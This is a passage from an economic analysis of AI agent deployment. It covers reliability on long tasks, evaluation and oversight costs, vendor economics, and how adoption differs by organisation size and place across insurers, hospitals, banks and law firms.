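Real agents get worse as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, and success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. GLM-4.5 Air, the best model on short tasks, came fourth on very long ones, so a buyer who tested only short claims could pick the wrong model. Giving the agents a simple memory of earlier events did not fix the problem.

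Insurers will also give better agents riskier work. Suppose a complex claim frees $60 of staff time, the model costs $5, review costs $15, and 2% of claims carry an error that costs $1,500. The expected loss from errors is $30 per claim, which leaves a margin of $10, about the same as for a simple claim. But non-model costs are $45 per claim, compared with $10 for a simple one. The insurer is right to take on these claims, and its spending on review and liability will rise because the agent has improved. Rising non-model costs therefore don't show that those costs hold deployment back.

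*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic, and recommends judging the whole course of a task, not just the result. For example, an agent that opens another customer's medical file has broken the law even if it reaches the right payout. Someone has to check for such violations, and longer tasks give them more to read.

Testing gets more expensive as errors get rarer. If a better model halves the insurer's 1% error rate, the insurer has to re-read about 3,000 claims instead of 1,500 to measure the rate with the same relative precision, which raises the cost of the test from $90,000 to $180,000. If the insurer's upkeep already covers one test a year, the extra $90,000 raises the more accurate agent's break-even volume from 60,900 to 68,700 claims, which cancels more than half of the gain from fewer errors. METR has a similar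 difficulty with the strongest models, and warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks.

Narayanan argues that each time models improve, someone has to evaluate them again for legal work, journalism and every other use, and he doubts that AI can take over this evaluation. An AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent, but cheap AI checks could still do part of the testing.

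Customers get better models too. Narayanan notes that AI has made it much easier to file a lawsuit, and it can also help a policyholder write a complaint about a denied claim. Today, many people whom insurers underpay never complain. Suppose the illustrative agent made half as many errors, but each one cost the insurer twice as much because more customers contested them. The insurer's expected loss would still be $4 a claim, but more of the customers it had wronged would get their money.

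## Which organisations and places get agents first?

If better models halved errors, review time and set-up costs, the illustrative insurer would break even at 31,000 claims a year. An insurer with 20,000 claims a year would still lose money, because connecting an agent to a payment system costs about the same however many claims the agent handles. At the original illustrative costs, insurers of different sizes would have the following results.

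| Claims a year | Fixed cost per claim | Total cost per claim | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $35.00 | $45.50 | −$510,000 |
| 73,700 | $9.50 | $20.00 | $0 |
| 100,000 | $7.00 | $17.50 | +$250,000 |
| 500,000 | $1.40 | $11.90 | +$4,050,000 |

A finished claim is worth $20, so the smallest insurer would pay more than twice what it saves. Large insurers often have more complicated systems, but this rarely cancels their advantage. If set-up cost the largest insurer $4.5 million instead of $1.5 million, it would still gain about $3 million a year.

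Permission costs can favour smaller insurers, because they rise with the number of states an insurer operates in. Suppose legal review costs an extra $20,000 per state. An insurer with 500,000 claims a year across 50 states pays $1 million, or $2 per claim in the first year. One with 20,000 claims a year in a single state pays $1 per claim.

### Sharing the cost through a vendor

A vendor can build most of an agent once and sell it many times. Suppose two thirds of the $1.5 million set-up cost is work that every insurer needs, and 50 customers share it. Each pays $20,000 for the shared part and $500,000 for its own part, which comes to about $173,000 a year over three years. With $200,000 of upkeep, the fixed cost is about $373,000 a year and the break-even volume falls to about 39,300 claims.

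Adding customers would barely lower the break-even point. Even if the shared part cost each customer nothing, the local work and the upkeep would keep it at about 38,600 claims. If the vendor also spread two thirds of the upkeep over its 50 customers, the break-even point would fall to about 25,500. To reach insurers with 20,000 claims, the vendor would also have to cut the local set-up work from $500,000 to about $342,000.

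These figures assume that the vendor charges only what the work costs. A vendor with no close competitor could charge more, especially to small customers. An insurer with 500,000 claims could build its own agent, so it would pay at most about 65 cents per claim above cost. An insurer with 50,000 claims would lose money building its own, so it would pay up to about $2 per claim above cost before it was better off without an agent.

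Brookings expects shared AI platforms to gather customers and data until some markets support only one provider, particularly in finance and health care. Leaving a provider can also be expensive. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) describes a study of British and Australian lawyers in which firms that tried to leave a software provider reported delays and fees to retrieve their data. The fees averaged £12,888 in Britain and A$24,861 in Australia.

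### Costs that each customer still pays

A vendor cannot clean up a customer's records, which may use different codes for the same kind of damage in different branches. It also cannot prove in advance that the agent works on those records. The illustrative $90,000 accuracy test uses about 1,500 claims, whatever the insurer's size. Spread over three years, the test costs 6 cents per claim for an insurer with 500,000 claims a year and $1.50 per claim for one with 20,000.

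Small insurers could pool their tests, with 50 of them contributing 30 claims each. That would measure the agent's average error rate but could hide a problem at one insurer. If one company's messy records tripled the agent's error rate there to 3%, the company would still have a 40% chance of seeing no errors in its 30 claims.

Staff training costs roughly the same per person everywhere, but a small firm may have nobody free to organise it. In a 2026 survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms, 27% of solo lawyers and 33% of small firms said finding time was their biggest hurdle in adopting new technology.

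### Hospitals

The best data on AI use by organisation size and location is about American hospitals. It covers tools that predict a patient's risk or draft text, few of which are agents, but it shows which hospitals can connect AI to patient records, and an agent would need that connection too. The table combines *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), with *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). Both use the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey and count only AI that works inside the records system.

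| Hospitals | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 26.8% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 34.4% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 42.4% |
| Rural | 56% | 25.4% |
| Urban | 81% | 35.5% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 16.9% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 41.1% |
| For-profit | 69% | 6.5% |
| Independent | 37% | 16.3% |
| Part of a hospital group | 86% | 38.5% |
| Records system from Epic | 90% | 48.8% |
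| Records system from another supplier | 50% | about 13% |

For predictive AI, whether a hospital belongs to a group matters more than its size. The gap in adoption between independent hospitals and those in groups is 49 percentage points, compared with 37 between the smallest and largest hospitals. Like the vendor in the insurance example, a hospital group can choose, connect and approve a tool once for all its members.

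A hospital's records supplier matters about as much. Among hospitals alike in ownership, supplier, earlier use of predictive AI and other respects, Everson and colleagues found that large ones were no more likely than small ones to be using generative AI or planning to within a year. Hospitals with Epic were still 22 percentage points more likely to be doing so than those with Oracle. A small hospital whose records system comes with AI tools seems to adopt them about as readily as a large one.

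But this comparison may understate the effect of size. If small hospitals are less likely to have Epic because they can't afford it, size affects their access to AI through the choice of supplier, and holding the supplier constant leaves out that effect.

Gaps also remain among hospitals with the same supplier. Yang and Graetz (2026) found in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* that 62.6% of 2,784 hospitals using Epic belonged to a health system that had adopted an AI scribe or was installing one. The adjusted rate was 65% in metropolitan areas and 54% elsewhere. It was 68% for the quarter of hospitals with the highest operating margins and 58% for the quarter with the lowest. The rural gap could be wider than these figures show, because a rural hospital counted as an adopter even if its health system had installed the scribe only in the city.

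Some of these differences have shrunk quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 61% of hospitals had generative AI inside their records system, up from 31.5%, and 77% used generative AI of some kind. After adjustment, rural hospitals were no longer significantly behind. For-profit hospitals had caught up with government-owned ones, which fits the 2024 survey, in which half of the for-profit hospitals planned to start within a year.

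The smallest remote hospitals, designated "critical access" by the government, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. Richwine and colleagues suggest that tools such as scribes spread more evenly because they depend less on well-organised data from the records system. An agent that orders tests or files insurance requests has to read and change those records, so small hospitals may be slower to adopt agents, as they have been with predictive AI.

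### Banks, law firms and other companies

There is less data on banks. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026) found that about 53% of community banks were piloting AI or using it in a few functions that year. In American Banker's *Bankers say they're AI fluent, but measurement is 'ad hoc'*, 26% of respondents at national banks with more than $100 billion in assets rated their organisation's AI fluency as high, compared with 4% at community banks with under $10 billion. As the title suggests, many respondents had no way of measuring it.

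Big banks also expect slightly larger savings from AI. In a survey of 73 respondents reported by S&P Global, banks with more than $50 billion in assets expected AI to cut their expenses by 5.6% over two to three years, compared with an average of 4.5 to 5% for all banks.

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports a much larger difference. It links the filings of 809 financial institutions to regulatory data and estimates that adopting generative AI lowered return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) by 5.17 percentage points at smaller banks and 1.29 at larger ones. American banks typically earn around 10 to 12% on equity, so the smaller ones would have lost nearly half their profit, which is hard to believe of AI projects at this stage. The paper counts a bank as an adopter if its filings mention generative AI, and it defines "smaller" as the bottom quarter of banks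 in one place and the bottom three quarters in another. Interest rates also rose sharply over the same years, which may have affected the two groups differently.

Regulators could reduce some of the disadvantage. ICBA, a trade group for community banks, reports in *Fed's Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026) that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in July 2026 that what suits large banks with complex AI is not appropriate for small banks with simple uses. Lighter supervision would cut a small bank's permission cost but not its integration cost. Small banks will often have to buy integration from vendors. The ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026) reports that bankers told the American Bankers Association they worry about depending on vendors, especially if they ignore AI until it is part of their core systems.

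The gap between large and small law firms in whether they use AI at all has become small. In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, reported in the ABA Journal, 46% of firms with 100 or more lawyers used AI, compared with 18% of lawyers working alone. In Clio's 2026 survey, 71% of lawyers working alone, 75% of small firms and 86% of mid-sized firms did. The size of the increase is uncertain because these are different surveys and 1,202 of Clio's nearly 3,000 respondents were its own customers.

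Law firms differ more in what they have formally adopted. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that described their technology used AI built for legal work in 2025. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that 34% of firms across the profession had adopted such tools, although 69% of individual legal professionals used generative AI. Above the Law's *Lessons from the ABA's Second Report* (2025) describes many of the most advanced legal tools as too expensive for small firms.

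Big firms also seem to earn more from AI than small ones. According to Clio figures in Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*, nearly 60% of the largest firms reported higher revenue from AI, compared with fewer than 33% of solo and small firms. Clio attributes this partly to pricing. A lawyer who bills by the hour and finishes a five-hour task in one hour earns 80% less for it, and 86% of solo lawyers had not changed their prices.

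Even among large companies, the largest adopt first. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) studied American public companies and found that the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely than the rest to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to organisations. But among the companies that bought it, larger ones used it less per employee.

### Places with simpler rules

Driverless taxis are a clear example of one product facing different rules in different states. Arizona mainly asked companies to certify that their cars could obey traffic law, while California required permits from two agencies. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, almost three years later.

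The rules probably don't explain the whole delay. Phoenix has wide, dry streets that are easier to drive on than San Francisco's, so the company had reason to start there anyway.

Arizona's approach also had a downside. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had no testing permit, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests.

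A single payer doesn't guarantee early deployment. The British government paid for the chest-scan tools in English hospitals, but each trust had its own systems and committees, and the tools arrived late. By contrast, Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, both pays for and makes the decisions about its single breast-screening programme, and it introduced AI across the programme in November 2021. Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues (2024) compared about 60,000 women screened in the year before with about 58,000 screened afterwards. Radiologists' reading work fell by a third, and the share of women found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. Part of that difference could come from other changes between the two years.

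The two countries used AI for different scans, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent with the American hospital data, where hospitals that belong to a group or share a records supplier are ahead. Shared records and a single decision seem to help more than a single source of money.

In *The returns on today's investments depend on economy-wide adoption*, the economist Michael Spence argues that national policy also matters. He contrasts China, whose government asks technology companies to build AI for particular sectors such as health care, with the United States, which leaves this to firms. The main evidence is that China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. But China produces over 30% of the world's manufacturing output, so its share of installations was a little under twice its share of output, and factory robots are weak evidence about agents in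 hospitals or banks.

Early leads in deploying agents may last, as Germany's lead in home solar did. They should fade faster if other places are held back by their rules, since legislatures can copy the leader's, and more slowly if the obstacle is thousands of hospitals with incompatible records.

### Firms that sell the finished service

A company can also handle claims for a small insurer instead of selling it claims software. The company runs the agent, employs the adjusters who check it and pays for the mistakes. The insurer then doesn't have to retrain staff or redesign its work, though it still has to give the company access to its records.

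Suppose such a company handles 20,000 claims a year for each of 25 insurers, or 500,000 in all. It spends $1.5 million on the agent and $100,000 on connecting each insurer, and yearly upkeep is $200,000 for the agent and $20,000 per connection. With the initial spending spread over three years, its fixed cost is about $4.07 per claim. Adding the usual $10.50 for the model, review and errors brings the total to $14.57. If it charges $17 per claim, it makes a profit of about $1.2 million a year, and each insurer saves $60,000 a year instead of losing $510,000 on an agent of its own.

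This illustrative business is vulnerable to rare large errors. One $2 million error in every 800,000 claims would add $2.50 to the cost of each claim, slightly more than the company's profit per claim. A single such error would cost more than a year's earnings, so the company would need capital or insurance before a careful customer relied on its promise to pay. If a start-up promises to carry the liability without either, its customers still bear the risk.

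A licence lets a company do work that a software vendor can only assist with. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to pursue unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its simplest letters cost £2. A business owed £300 would rarely pay a conventional solicitor to chase it, so the firm probably serves many people who would otherwise have no lawyer.

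The authorisation also bars the system from proposing case law, where language models often invent sources, and requires the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Someone therefore has to check at least a sample of the work, and £2 won't pay for much of a solicitor's time.

American law is more restrictive. Most states bar non-lawyers from owning a share of a law firm, which keeps ordinary investors out. Arizona dropped that rule in 2021 and licenses firms with outside owners, but those firms still need lawyers admitted in another state to practise that state's law. Many states also bar companies that doctors don't own from practising medicine. A new medical firm with a good agent may therefore have to set up a separate doctor-owned practice and get licensed again in each state it enters.

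Firms that skip the licence risk action by regulators. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" to American consumers. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed like a lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

### Patients and customers

Patients in poorer places are somewhat less likely to be treated in a hospital that uses AI. In the 2025 survey, hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 5.5 percentage points less likely to use generative AI than similar hospitals elsewhere. In 2024, hospitals with the most patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, also lagged, at 24% against 33%. In 2025 there was no significant difference after adjustment.

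It isn't clear how much these patients lose. Scribes save doctors a little time, and the English chest-scan tools barely improved health. Some tools, such as the software that 45% of hospitals use to suggest billing codes, mainly help the hospital's finances, and a patient may be no worse off without them. The loss would be much larger if agents became able to do work that small hospitals can't staff.

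There is better evidence that some patients get AI with less checking. ONC reports that small, rural and independent hospitals are less likely to test predictive tools for accuracy and bias on their own patients. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 47% tested most or all of their models for accuracy, tested them for bias, and evaluated them after installation. Based on the figures in Everson and colleagues' study, slightly more than half of the hospitals already using generative AI did not do all three checks, and almost a quarter did none. The survey asked about checks on predictive tools, so these hospitals may have tested their generative tools more carefully.

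Clients of small law firms may face a similar risk. More than half of solo and small firms have no policy on AI, and most rely on general chatbots, which are cheaper than legal products. Law360 reported that courts issued at least 160 orders in 2025 that punished lawyers or threatened to over material AI had invented, and most involved small firms. Most law firms are small, however, so this doesn't show that lawyers at small firms make the mistake more often than other lawyers.

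An insurer could also check poorer customers' claims less without intending to, if those customers complain less. The illustrative insurer stops checking claims once it bears less than 60% of the cost of its errors. It would therefore check the claims of a group that complains often enough to make it bear 80% of that cost, but not those of a group that rarely complains and leaves it bearing only 40%. Complaints are rare in health insurance. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Nobody seems to have measured whether insurers check some groups' claims less than others'.

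Poorer places have gained from banks' use of AI in lending. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* links Census data on banks' technology to their loans, and uses each bank's distance from AI vendors to separate the effect of AI from that of other differences between banks. Banks that used more AI lent more to distant small businesses, especially in poorer areas and those with few banks. These borrowers paid lower interest rates and defaulted less often, which suggests that the software helped banks recognise good borrowers they couldn't meet in person. Local banks that used to serve these borrowers may have lost customers.
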